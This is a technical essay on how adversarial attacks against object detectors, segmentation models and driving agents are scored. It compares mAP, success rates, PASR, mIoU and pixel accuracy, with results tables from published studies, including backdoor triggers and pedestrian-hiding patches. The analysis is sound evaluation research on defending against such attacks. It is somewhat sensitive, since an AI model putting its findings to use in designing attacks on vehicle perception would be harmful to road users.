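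Chow and colleagues report success rates only for the mislabelling attacks. When the attacker wanted the least likely class, nearly all objects got a wrong name, but fewer than 80% got the one the attacker had chosen. When the attacker wanted the most likely wrong class, only a small share of objects got some other wrong name. Yet mAP was lower for the least likely class on all six detectors. mAP measures the damage to correct detections, so it doesn't show how often objects get the name the attacker chose.

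Other papers use "attack success rate" for different quantities. *Fast Local Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the relative drop in mAP, 1 − (attacked mAP / clean mAP), and reports 0.98 on COCO. This means the detector lost 98% of its mAP, not that the attack hid 98% of the objects. Unlike a relative drop in a classifier's accuracy, a relative drop in mAP isn't a share of anything countable. In the example, four invented boxes give a "success rate" of 53% even though the detector still finds every car.

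Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, list further definitions. For one attack, an image is a success only if no boxes remain. Another measure, the "image-level blind degree", is the share of images in which the detector still detects at least one object above a confidence threshold, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The survey also suggests false positive rate as a sign of fabrication, but its formula requires the number of true negatives, which are absent objects that the detector didn't detect. Nobody can count those in a photograph, so false boxes per image would be more practical.

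*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a detector and later activates with a trigger such as a mug. Like earlier work, it keeps the attacker's goals separate. The six goals are targeted and untargeted misclassification, disappearance and generation of objects. The average success rate depends heavily on which trigger sizes and positions are included. A 50-pixel trigger reached a success rate of 87% at the size and position used in training. In another test, with triggers of 10 to 40 pixels in 144 positions across the image, the average was only about 4%.

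### The same drop from different errors

In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) sent radio interference into a camera's cable, putting coloured strips across its pictures. They did not optimise the strips against any model, so the strips are not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. But the study counted hidden and invented objects separately, which makes it the clearest real example of what mAP leaves out.

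The researchers took 94 pairs of photographs from a bridge over a road, each pair with and without interference, and selected 85 similar pairs from an older collection of photographs of a monitor. These are the results for a YOLOv8 detector that they had fine-tuned on the clean pictures:

| | Street photographs | Photographs of a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Relative drop in mAP | 54% | 54% |
| Images with at least one new error | 60% | 61% |
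| Objects missed | 92 | 94 |
| Objects invented | 38 | 1 |
| Mean precision under attack | 86.5% | 99.8% |
| Mean recall under attack | 63.4% | 44.1% |

The drop in mAP and the success rate per image are almost identical in the two columns. But on the street photographs the detector invented 38 objects, 34 of them trucks, and on the photographs of the monitor it invented one. Precision and recall show the difference. (Zhang and colleagues removed by hand the errors that they did not attribute to the interference, so the counts depend partly on their judgement.)

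In the same study, fine-tuning made YOLOv8 far more fragile as measured by the relative drop in mAP, but more robust as measured by success rate. Before fine-tuning, its mAP on the photographs of the monitor fell from an already low 28.5% to 26.8%, a relative drop of 6%, while the success rate was 86.7%. After fine-tuning, the relative drop was 54% and the success rate was 61%.

The fine-tuned model did better under attack, with an mAP of 37.3% compared with 26.8% for the original model. The relative drop is misleading here because the original model had little mAP to lose. The success rate has a different weakness, since it counts an image with one new error the same as an image with ten.

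### A second test of the same attacks

Nguyen and colleagues left success rates out of their experiments because papers define success differently. They reran five published attacks on COCO's 5,000 validation images and compared the relative drops in mAP. One of the attacks was TOG, which they ran for ten steps with a budget of 10/255, slightly larger than the budget Chow and colleagues had allowed.

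The attack did far less damage this time. The untargeted version reduced YOLOv3's mAP from a clean 52.8% to 21.7%, the vanishing version to 32.1% and the fabrication version to 38.3%. In the 2020 study, the same three versions reduced the mAP of a YOLOv3 trained on COCO to 3.52%, 0.41% and 1.46%.

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the attack for different software and used different trained detectors, and they warn that such changes may make their results differ from the originals. As with classifiers, a weak attack can make a detector look robust, so the higher scores are poor evidence that their YOLOv3 is harder to fool.

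Even within the new experiment, the ranking of the attacks depends on the number of steps. The untargeted version lowered mAP most with ten steps, but the vanishing version lowered it most with one step (24% compared with 15%). The vanishing attack also caused a larger drop than fabrication in both cases (39% compared with 27% after ten steps). That doesn't show it is more dangerous, because fabrication may have added many low-confidence boxes, which barely affect AP.

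The clean scores also show why it is important to check which mAP a paper reports. The survey defines mAP as an average over IoU thresholds, but it reports 58.1% for a Faster R-CNN and 52.8% for YOLOv3. Chen and colleagues measured 62.0% and 56.4% for their versions of these detectors at a threshold of 0.5, and 40.7% and 33.4% when they averaged over thresholds. The survey's scores are therefore very probably AP at 0.5.

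### Attacks that transfer, and a study that reports mAR

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one detector and tries it on another. The usual measure is the second detector's mAP. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on YOLOv3 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on eight other detectors, using the 5,000 COCO validation images. As a control, they resized the clean images in the same way and added random noise.

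Theirs is one of the few attack studies here to report average recall. They note that earlier work mostly looked at mAP, and they use mAR to measure how well an attack hides objects. All figures are percentages:

| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP with random noise | mAP under attack | mAR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 14.6 | 27.4 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 16.3 | 32.2 |
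| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 20.4 | 32.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 19.1 | 30.1 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 22.3 | 32.9 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 23.8 | 41.6 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 35.0 | 47.9 |

The paper's figures show that the attack more than halved mAP on six of the eight detectors, although the abstract claims it did so on all eight. Hybrid Task Cascade lost slightly less than half of its mAP, and EfficientDet, the most accurate of the eight, lost 35%.

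Chen and colleagues do not report mAR on clean images, which makes their mAR scores under attack less useful. Cascade Mask R-CNN and Hybrid Task Cascade have similar mAP under attack, but their mAR differs by almost nine points. The attack may have hidden fewer objects from Hybrid Task Cascade, or that detector may have had higher recall to begin with. Comparisons between attacks are more reliable, because each detector's clean score is the same for every attack. The study tested three other attacks on the same eight detectors, and the four attacks rank in the same order by mAR as by mAP.

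The noise column shows that some of the damage had nothing to do with the attack's design. Faster R-CNN lost 23.7 points under attack, but 9.1 points to resizing and random noise alone. The noise was somewhat stronger on average than the perturbation, so it may overstate this share. A standard attack computed on an image classifier reduced the same detector's mAP to 35.4%, while noise reduced it further, to 31.6%.

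Lian and colleagues include a similar control. Their attack replaces the background of an image and leaves the objects untouched. It reduced the mAP of a YOLOv5 model from 0.689 to 0.261, which they report as a fall of 62.1%. The control, a background of random noise, reduced mAP to 0.593. The attack's mAP is 56% lower than that.

Liao and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the relative mAP drop on the new detector by the relative drop on the detector for which the attacker computed the perturbation. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, that detector was YOLOv3, whose mAP fell from 33.4% to 0.7%, a relative drop of 98%. Faster R-CNN's relative drop was 58%, so its ratio is 0.59. EfficientDet's ratio is 0.36. This ratio makes weak attacks look better than they are. An attack that reduces mAP by a relative 20% on both detectors gets a perfect ratio of 1, although it does far less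 harm to either.

It is hard to predict from detectors' designs whether an attack made for one will work on another. Chow and colleagues tested perturbations from Faster R-CNN on SSD300, which uses the same underlying image network, and SSD300's mAP fell only from 76.11% to 75.80%. Changing the image size can also undo an attack. The DAG attack reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to about 3% at 600 by 600 pixels, but when they shrank the attacked images to 300 by 300, its mAP was 62.89%, close to its clean score of 65.33% at that size.

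A detector that scores low under a direct attack doesn't necessarily score low under a transfer attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested every pairing of seven detectors on 500 images, using an attack called EBAD. A small version of YOLOv3 lost 43% of its mAP to perturbations computed on itself, the largest drop of the seven. It lost only 4% on average to perturbations computed on the other six, the smallest drop.

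## When mAP falls but the pedestrian is still detected

An attacker can try to make a car overlook a pedestrian by fixing a printed pattern to the pedestrian's chest. Researchers usually judge such patches by how far they lower a detector's mAP. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that this overstates the danger. They show images on which mAP falls to nearly zero even though the detector still puts at least one box on every person.

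*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) still presents an mAP of 6.95% on INRIA, a set of everyday photographs of people, as evidence of a strong attack. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a similar study with patches on trucks, attributes its larger mAP drop to misplaced boxes and false positives. Cao and colleagues consider these errors harmless as long as a box still covers part of the person.

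### How a detected person becomes a miss

A patch can split one person's box into several overlapping ones. Cao and colleagues, for example, saw a detector put one box on the head and another on the patch and lower body. A patch can also leave a single box that covers only the upper body. In either case, no box counts as a detection unless its IoU with the whole person reaches 0.5.

Suppose a pedestrian's correct box is 60 pixels wide and 180 high. After the attack, the detector returns a box of the same width that covers only the top 81 pixels, so the IoU is 81/180, or 0.45. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, uses a threshold of 0.5, so by its standard the attack has turned one true positive into one false positive and one false negative. If this is the only person in the test, precision, recall and AP all fall from 1 to 0. If the detector instead returned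 three overlapping boxes of the same width, each covering 80 pixels of the correct box's height, each would have an IoU of 0.44, giving three false positives and one false negative.

A car that received any of these boxes would probably still brake, because the box would show that someone was ahead. Cao and colleagues assume this but did not test it, and it may not always hold. A system that estimates distance from box height would place the 81-pixel pedestrian at 2.2 times the true distance, so someone 10 metres ahead would seem to be 22 metres away.

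The ordinary success rate has the same problem. Cao and colleagues define it as the share of people with no true positive at the same IoU threshold, so it is 100% in this example. But surplus boxes don't affect it, so three fragments count the same as one.

### Counting only people who vanish

Their alternative is the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR). A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches the person's box at all, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden:

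hidden(person) = 1 if IoU(person, box) = 0 for every predicted box, otherwise 0

PASR = images with at least one hidden person / images tested

The test includes only images in which the detector found a person before the attack. In the example above, the upper-body box touches the pedestrian, so PASR is zero.

Cao and colleagues tested 11 detectors on nine datasets, seven of them from driving. The datasets are not fully independent. According to the paper, one is a subset of another, one is derived from another, and one contains the video frames just before those of another. The researchers compared their own attack, P³A, with 13 published attacks and a patch of random noise.

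These are some of the results for Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. The attackers computed the patches on other detectors, usually YOLOv2. All figures are percentages, and the rank among all 15 patches is in brackets, where 1 is the strongest attack.

| Patch | mAP under attack | Ordinary success rate | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| P³A | 27.0 (1) | 52.6 (1) | 47.5 (1) |
| T-SEA | 53.4 (2) | 32.4 (5) | 26.0 (14) |
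| AdvTshirt | 62.9 (3) | 36.5 (2) | 44.9 (2) |
| NAP | 65.0 (4) | 34.4 (3) | 43.1 (3) |
| CAP | 65.5 (5) | 32.0 (7) | 38.4 (9) |
| AdvPatch | 74.7 (14) | 24.4 (14) | 31.6 (13) |
| Random noise | 82.5 (15) | 17.0 (15) | 23.1 (15) |

T-SEA ranks second by mAP but second to last by PASR, where it scores only three points above random noise. It lowers mAP more than AdvTshirt does, but AdvTshirt completely hides a person in far more images. On YOLOv3, T-SEA and a patch called AdvTexture have almost the same PASR (36.16% and 36.18%), but mAP is 32% under T-SEA and 70% under AdvTexture. These results are good evidence that a large fall in mAP can come mostly from broken or shrunken boxes.

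But the three measures agree on some rankings. P³A ranks first by all three in the table, and most of the other patches rank roughly the same by each. T-SEA ranks second by all three on YOLOv2, the detector its patch was made for.

P³A also has an advantage under PASR, since Cao and colleagues designed it to reduce the overlap of boxes as well as their confidence, but it still sometimes scores lower than a rival patch. When they trained P³A and T-SEA on YOLOv4 and tested them on INRIA, P³A reduced mAP slightly further (to 22.4%, compared with 24.6%) and had a higher ordinary success rate (54.6% compared with 41.4%), but its PASR was lower (17.4% compared with 23.3%).

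The noise patch is a useful control here too. Its PASR is between 16% and 23% on the eight detectors compared, so a fair part of every patch's score is unrelated to its design.

### A stray box and a crowded street

The rule that no box may touch the person is very strict. Suppose a patch suppresses every detection of one pedestrian, but the correct box around her neighbour overlaps her ground-truth box by a few pixels. She doesn't count as hidden, although the detector missed her. As written, the formula doesn't require the overlapping box to be labelled "person", so a box around a parked car behind her would also prevent the attack from counting as a success.

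An intermediate threshold would help. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, attributes a detection to a patch if their IoU is at least 0.10. The threshold is low because patches often produce many small, overlapping boxes. If PASR used 0.10 instead of zero, the upper-body box would still count as a detection, but a neighbour's box that barely overlaps the pedestrian would not. Matching each box to only one person would also prevent a close neighbour's box from counting as a detection of someone the detector missed.

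The rule for images has the opposite fault, because it makes success easier when an image contains more people. If an attack hides each of n people independently with probability p, the chance that it hides at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, the attack succeeds on 10% of images with one person, 41% of images with five, and 65% of images with ten. Misses in the same image probably tend to occur together, because the people share the same light and wear the same patch, so the real figure for ten may be lower. Still, a PASR of 50% could mean that an attack hides half of the pedestrians who appear alone, or only 13% of those who appear in groups of five.

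Counting images instead of people can raise PASR above the ordinary success rate. If both measures counted people, PASR could never be higher, because anyone whom no box touches is also a miss under the ordinary success rate. Cao and colleagues report both measures for 16 patches, eight of their own and eight from T-SEA. On INRIA, PASR is lower for all 16. On bdd100k, a set of driving images, it is higher for 12 of the 16, which only the switch to counting images can explain. One P³A patch has a PASR of 77% and an ordinary success rate of 70% on that dataset.

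Cao and colleagues defend the rule because missing even one critical pedestrian can prevent a car from stopping, but PASR gives a person on a distant pavement the same weight as one in front of the bumper. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) accounts for likely harm. In its example scene, a detector finds five of nine road users with no false positives, so precision is 100% and recall is 56%. The safety score is zero because one of the four missed road users is a cyclist, and a collision with that cyclist would probably be fatal.

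They also appeal to regulation, quoting the American standard for automatic emergency braking as requiring a "100% pass rate". Their footnote links to AB Dynamics, a company that sells vehicle-testing equipment, not to the standard itself. In any case, such a standard tests whether the car brakes, so it is a better argument for measuring braking than for any way of counting boxes.

Cao and colleagues use the detector's clean output as the reference, so they don't count pedestrians that the detector misses even without a patch. If a detector finds only four of ten pedestrians and an attack changes nothing, PASR is zero and mAP is 100%, although the detector misses six pedestrians.

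### From missed boxes to missed braking

A single image can't show how long a person stays hidden. Cao and colleagues also filmed from a car approaching a standing person at about 7 km/h, and measured the longest unbroken period in which a detector returned no box for the person. It was 2.30 seconds with P³A, 0.40 with AdvPatch, 0.30 with T-SEA and 0.17 with NAP. This measure is more informative than PASR, but the test had no driving system acting on the detections. The 2.30-second gap began about 4 metres from the person, so the detector must have found the person just before that, and a real car might already have been braking.

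Driving systems usually include a tracker, which keeps a record of an object for a short time after the detector stops detecting it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how this affects attacks that hide stop signs. They filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often each detector found them at each distance, and used those rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and controls. They tried five combinations of attack and detector, with success rates of up to 71.2% on the detector alone. The car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds.

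One attack on YOLOv3 had an overall success rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so the tracker had picked up the sign before the car had to brake.

The 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is the share of frames without a detection, averaged over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign in the five farthest. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the attack added less than five points. Existing attacks had failed partly because they weren't designed for the distances that matter. When the researchers redesigned them to account for the whole vehicle, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

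Commercial cars can keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four car models. The attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, a success rate of 6.67% compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers attribute much of the gap to this memory. With it, a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each of ten such moments, it succeeds at all ten only 35% of the time.

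A car can't store a walking pedestrian's position in this way. But according to the same study, an ordinary tracker can hold an object for up to about three seconds, so it could probably bridge the gaps of under half a second in Cao and colleagues' test. The 2.30-second gap is more worrying.

More recent studies have attacked complete driving agents in CARLA, a driving simulator. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) put patches on the road to stop or steer three agents. The stopping patches worked on all three. The steering patches changed the model's predicted path in two agents, TCP and NEAT, but neither car left its lane. TCP ignores the model if the predicted path points too far from the next GPS target, and the attack succeeded only after the researchers switched off this rule. In NEAT, the attack failed even then,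 probably because of the controller that turns the predicted path into steering. In a test of the model alone, the steering attacks would have counted as successes.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tried to make a car stop for a sign that wasn't there. They disguised a stop-sign patch as a red flower and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts. With one standing pedestrian, the patch raised the agent's average number of stop-sign reports per run from 10.1 to 18.2, but the car never stopped for a sign in ten runs. With two pedestrians, who each wore half of the picture, the results were:

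| Pedestrians and shirts | Stop-sign reports per run | Full stops in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing, patch | 25.8 | 0 |
| Standing, plain flower | 26.3 | 0 |
| Walking beside the car, patch | 22.3 | 5 |
| Walking beside the car, plain flower | 23.0 | 3 |
| Walking beside the car, no picture | 13.0 | 1 |

The agent falsely detected more stop signs when the pedestrians stood still, but the car stopped only when they walked, which kept them in view for longer. Ranking the two versions of the attack by false detections would therefore have put the harmless one above the one that stopped the car. Ten runs are too few to show that the patch works better than the plain flower.

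Detection errors can still be harmful. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), altered stop signs lowered a detector's performance in CARLA and delayed the car's automatic braking.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) gives a reason to worry about boxes that are merely in the wrong place. It studies cars that share what their sensors detect, and the attack uses false data rather than an altered image. The attacker made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear just outside it. In four of ten cases, the victim's car decided to brake later, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left. PASR would count these attacks as failures if the displaced box still overlapped the real vehicle.

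## Global correct rate and mIoU: attacks on segmentation models

An attack on a segmentation model can ruin part of the output and leave the rest intact. Some recent studies, such as Sharawy et al. (2026), measure the damage with both global correct rate and mIoU. The two scores come from the same table of pixel counts, but they can produce different rankings of attack strength.

### Two scores from one table

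The table is a confusion matrix. It has a row for each labelled class and a column for each predicted class, and the entry nᵢⱼ is the number of pixels with label i that the model assigned to class j. Correct pixels are on the diagonal, where i = j. With K classes:

global correct rate = Σᵢ nᵢᵢ / Σᵢ Σⱼ nᵢⱼ

IoUᵢ = nᵢᵢ / (Σⱼ nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ nⱼᵢ − nᵢᵢ)

mIoU = (Σᵢ IoUᵢ) / K

In the IoU formula, the row sum counts the pixels labelled as class i, and the column sum counts the pixels predicted as class i. Correct pixels are in both sums, so the formula subtracts them once, which gives the usual TP / (TP + FP + FN).

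The name "global correct" comes from the reference code of torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Debian's *utils.py*, a copy of that code, prints the share of correct pixels under this name. ChainerCV, another image library, calls it "pixel_accuracy", and MMDetection3D's *Source code for mmdet3d.core.evaluation.seg_eval* calls it "overall acc". Attack papers mostly use "pixel accuracy" or "aAcc". The torchvision code adds the counts from all images to one matrix and computes the scores at the end, so its mIoU describes the whole test set.

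Pixels marked "ignore" don't enter the matrix. PASCAL VOC, for example, gives unlabelled pixels the value 255, which caused an error for the user who started the forum thread *Having trouble with VOC 2012 segmentation with the void = 255 label*. The torchvision code drops every pixel whose label is not one of the K classes, so an attack can change the predictions for those pixels without affecting either score.

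The choice of which pixels to ignore can shift the scores by several points even before any attack. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes, researchers usually ignore the background. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation*, count it as an extra class because a real attacker can change those pixels too. One of their ordinary models has a pixel accuracy of 80.2% and an mIoU of 43.8% when the background is ignored, but 75.5% and 41.1% when it is counted.

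Torchvision also prints an "average row correct" for each class, which is the diagonal entry divided by the row sum. This is recall, because the rows are labels rather than predictions. The code uses its first argument for the rows and checks only that argument for values outside the K classes. Only labels can have such values, for example 255. PyTorch's *confusion matrix* documentation for Ignite, a related library, has the same calculation with named variables, and there the rows are clearly labels. A reply in the forum thread *Semantic segmentation evaluation metrics (from torchvision references)* explains the value as precision, the share of pixels predicted as a class that really belong to it, but this appears to be the wrong way round.

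The user who asked the question had a model with two classes, background and one kind of object, and a row score of 88.2% for the object. This score is recall, so the model missed 11.8% of the object's pixels. Someone who mistook it for precision would conclude that 11.8% of the pixels the model marked as the object were background. The mistake doesn't affect the other scores, because swapping rows and columns changes neither the global correct rate nor any IoU. The global correct rate was 99.5% but the object's IoU was only 86.9%, so even without an attack, the share of correct pixels is a poor measure of how well a model segments a small object.

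### Ten wrong pixels

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 90 labelled "road" and 10 labelled "pedestrian", and the model classifies them all correctly. One attack makes the model label every pixel as road. Another makes it label ten road pixels as pedestrian but leaves its labels for the pedestrian pixels unchanged.

| Output | Global correct rate | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
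| No attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pedestrian erased | 0.90 | 90/100 = 0.90 | 0/10 = 0 | 0.45 |
| Ten road pixels labelled "pedestrian" | 0.90 | 80/90 = 0.89 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.69 |

Both attacks cause the model to misclassify ten pixels, so the global correct rate is 0.90 for both. Their mIoU differs because the pedestrian class counts for half of the mean, although it covers only a tenth of the image. Erasing the pedestrian reduces the intersection for that class to zero, so its IoU is zero. Adding false pedestrian pixels increases only the union, so the IoU falls but stays above zero.

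To lower the global correct rate, an attacker should therefore target the pixels that are easiest to change, most of which will usually belong to large regions such as road or sky. Targeting the small classes is more effective for lowering mIoU.

### The Segmentation Ensemble Attack

Early attacks on segmentation models were borrowed from image classification, where an attack is finished once the model's single prediction is wrong. On a segmentation model, the same method wastes effort on pixels that are already misclassified. Croce and colleagues compared six attacks that weight pixels differently, and none was best at every perturbation budget. One attack, which ignores misclassified pixels, was the weakest of the six at 4/255, where it left a robust model with 90.4% pixel accuracy. At 16/255 it was the strongest and left the model with 8.4%.

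They therefore combined several attacks into the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), much as Croce and Hein had done for classifiers with AutoAttack. Each component runs for 300 steps, starting with twice the allowed perturbation budget and shrinking the perturbation in stages until it fits. The 2023 version of the paper has four components and the 2024 version has three, so an SEA score is incomplete without the version.

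The researchers ran the 2023 ensemble on models for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. At 4/255, it reduced an ordinary PASCAL VOC model's pixel accuracy from 93.4% to zero and its mIoU from 77.2% to zero. The next table is for a model they trained on images perturbed with a budget of 4/255, which has a clean pixel accuracy of 92.7% and mIoU of 75.2%. Croce and colleagues took SegPGD (2022) and CosPGD (2023) as the state-of-the-art single attacks. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU, in per cent.

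| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0 / 65.5 | 88.6 / 65.0 | 88.3 / 63.8 |
| 8/255 | 78.2 / 47.5 | 74.6 / 39.4 | 71.2 / 37.0 |
| 12/255 | 58.2 / 28.3 | 45.8 / 15.0 | 27.4 / 8.1 |
| 16/255 | 38.0 / 17.2 | 26.2 / 7.1 | 4.2 / 0.9 |

(The paper reports the single attacks and the ensemble separately, but the clean accuracy indicates that the model is the same.)

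At 4/255, the earlier attacks were nearly as good as the ensemble. At 12/255, SegPGD overstated the model's pixel accuracy by 18 points and its mIoU by 7, while CosPGD overstated them by 31 and 20 points. Tests at 4/255 alone would have given no reason to distrust either attack.

Part of this gap comes from extra computation. SegPGD and CosPGD ran for 100 steps, while the ensemble's four attacks ran for 1,200 in total. But one of the new attacks reached a pixel accuracy of 38.8% at 12/255 with only 100 steps, seven points lower than SegPGD. So better attack design accounts for at least seven of the 18 points, and longer runs and the combination of attacks account for most of the rest.

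The finding also casts doubt on earlier defences. The SegPGD paper reported an mIoU of 17.0% at 8/255 for its best defended model, measured with SegPGD itself. Croce and colleagues suspect this is too high but couldn't check because the model wasn't available.

The ensemble's scores are still upper bounds on the true worst-case scores. All its attacks use gradients, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable test should also include other kinds of attack, such as random search. They did run a common check for misleading gradients, which is to try perturbations computed on other models. If these had done more damage than SEA, the direct attack would clearly have been failing. At 8/255, SEA reduced one robust ADE20K model to 33.3% pixel accuracy, while perturbations transferred from another adversarially trained model reduced it only to 63.1%.

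### Stronger by one score, weaker by the other

In the tests of that robust model, mIoU fell much faster than pixel accuracy. At 8/255 the model kept 77% of its clean pixel accuracy but only 49% of its clean mIoU. At 12/255 it kept 30% of its pixel accuracy and 11% of its mIoU. Sharawy and colleagues' strongest attack left a similar gap. Background is the most common class in PASCAL VOC, so a model that still recognises background can keep a fairly high pixel accuracy even when it misses many of the objects.

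A change in the attack can move the two scores in opposite directions. Croce and colleagues replaced SegPGD's step-size rule with AutoAttack's. At a budget of 8/255, pixel accuracy fell from 74.6% to 74.2% but mIoU rose from 39.4% to 41.3%, although they say the change lowered both scores at every budget.

The 2024 version of the ensemble makes use of the difference. Two of its three components aim at pixel accuracy. One of these, masked cross-entropy, ignores pixels that are already wrong, and the other, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, gives them less weight the more confidently wrong they are. The third component is a class-balanced form of masked cross-entropy, which gives small classes more weight and so aims at mIoU. These are the results at 8/255 for a PASCAL VOC model with the same design and training as the one in the last table:

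| Attack | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon | 73.9% | 41.3% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| Class-balanced masked cross-entropy | 77.5% | 38.4% |
| Ensemble of three | 71.7% | 34.6% |

The two scores rank the three attacks in opposite orders. The difference between the first two rows is too small to mean much, but the class-balanced attack is clearly the weakest by pixel accuracy and the strongest by mIoU. Croce and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, and the class-balanced attack's scores varied by only about 0.2 points.

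Across six robust models and three budgets, the class-balanced attack never produced the lowest pixel accuracy of the three attacks. It produced the lowest mIoU in 15 of the 18 cases, including one tie. The exceptions were the three PASCAL VOC models at 4/255, the smallest budget.

The ranking of defences can also depend on the metric. On ADE20K, one model started from an ordinary image classifier and was trained against five-step attacks, while another started from a robust classifier and was trained against two-step attacks. At 4/255, the first had higher pixel accuracy (52.4% compared with 46.0%) but lower mIoU (14.0% compared with 15.4%). Its clean mIoU was also much lower (26.1% compared with 34.7%), so it probably recognised fewer of the rare classes even without an attack.

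### The worst perturbation for each image

An ensemble produces several perturbed versions of every image, and the evaluator has to decide which one to count. For pixel accuracy, the evaluator can choose the version of each image with the fewest correct pixels. This gives the lowest total for the test set because the total is the sum of the correct pixels in each image.

This doesn't work for mIoU, because a class's IoU is a ratio of two totals over the whole test set. The version of one image that lowers the ratio most can depend on which versions of the other images are used.

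Take the image with 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels again, and suppose an ensemble offers two perturbations. One erases half the pedestrian, which makes 5 pixels wrong. The other paints 15 road pixels as pedestrian. The rest of the test set has 900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels. This is the mIoU over the whole set:

| Rest of the test set | Half the pedestrian erased | 15 road pixels painted |
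|---|---|---|
| All pixels correct | 0.975 | 0.932 |
| All pedestrians erased | 0.475 | 0.487 |

If the model segments the other images correctly, painting does more damage. If the attack has erased every other pedestrian, erasing half of this one does more damage, because the five pixels it removes are half of all the pedestrian pixels the model still finds. Painting always lowers pixel accuracy more, because it causes 15 errors and erasing causes five.

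Finding the true worst-case mIoU for an ensemble of attacks would mean comparing combinations of one attack per image across the test set. PASCAL VOC has 1,449 validation images, so an ensemble of three attacks allows 3¹⁴⁴⁹ combinations.

In 2023, Croce and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the perturbation with the lowest pixel accuracy for each image and computing mIoU on those same images. They argued that pixel accuracy is the natural goal for an attack that treats each image separately, and noted that mIoU is also zero when every pixel is wrong. At moderate budgets, however, the model still classifies most pixels correctly. The mIoU they report is therefore an actual score for one set of perturbed images, but not necessarily the lowest that the same attacks could produce.

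The 2024 version uses a greedy search to lower mIoU directly, making its choice for one image at a time instead of trying every combination. The search can miss the best combination, but it still lowers mIoU noticeably. At 8/255, the PASCAL VOC model had a pixel accuracy of 71.2% and an mIoU of 37.0% under the 2023 ensemble. A model with the same design and training had a pixel accuracy of 71.7% and an mIoU of 34.6% under the 2024 ensemble, which is therefore stronger by mIoU although very slightly weaker by pixel accuracy.

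Not all of this comes from the new class-balanced attack. The other two attacks left mIoU at 40.6% and 41.3% on their own, but choosing well between their perturbations for each image reduced it to 35.2%, more than five points lower than either attack alone.

### When an attack on a map has succeeded

An attack on a classifier either changes the predicted label or doesn't. A segmentation model labels every pixel, about two million in one Cityscapes photograph, and it isn't obvious how many have to be wrong for an attack to count as successful. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) point out this ambiguity in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*. They also argue that mIoU is biased towards small regions and doesn't show how close an attack came to its goal of making every pixel wrong.

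Their alternative is the attack pixel success rate (APSR), the share of labelled pixels in an image that the model gets wrong under attack:

APSR = labelled pixels with a wrong class / all labelled pixels

APSR is one minus the pixel accuracy of the attacked image. The paper adds a threshold, under which an attack on an image succeeds if its APSR is at least 99%.

With the threshold, an attack either succeeds or fails on each image, as in image classification. Researchers can then look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds on each image and plot the share of failures against perturbation size. On an ordinary Cityscapes model, Rony and colleagues' attack, ALMA prox, succeeded on every image with perturbations smaller than 0.55/255. An older attack, DAG, needed 8/255 to succeed on about three quarters of them. Rony and colleagues contrast their result with an early study by Arnab and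 colleagues, in which models still had an mIoU of around 50% at 1/255. The models differ, but a gap this large suggests that the early attacks were weak.

Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, and the median perturbation that ALMA prox needed for this model was 0.24 of a step. Saving such an image with each value rounded to the nearest step would remove the perturbation completely. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they tested produces valid 8-bit images.

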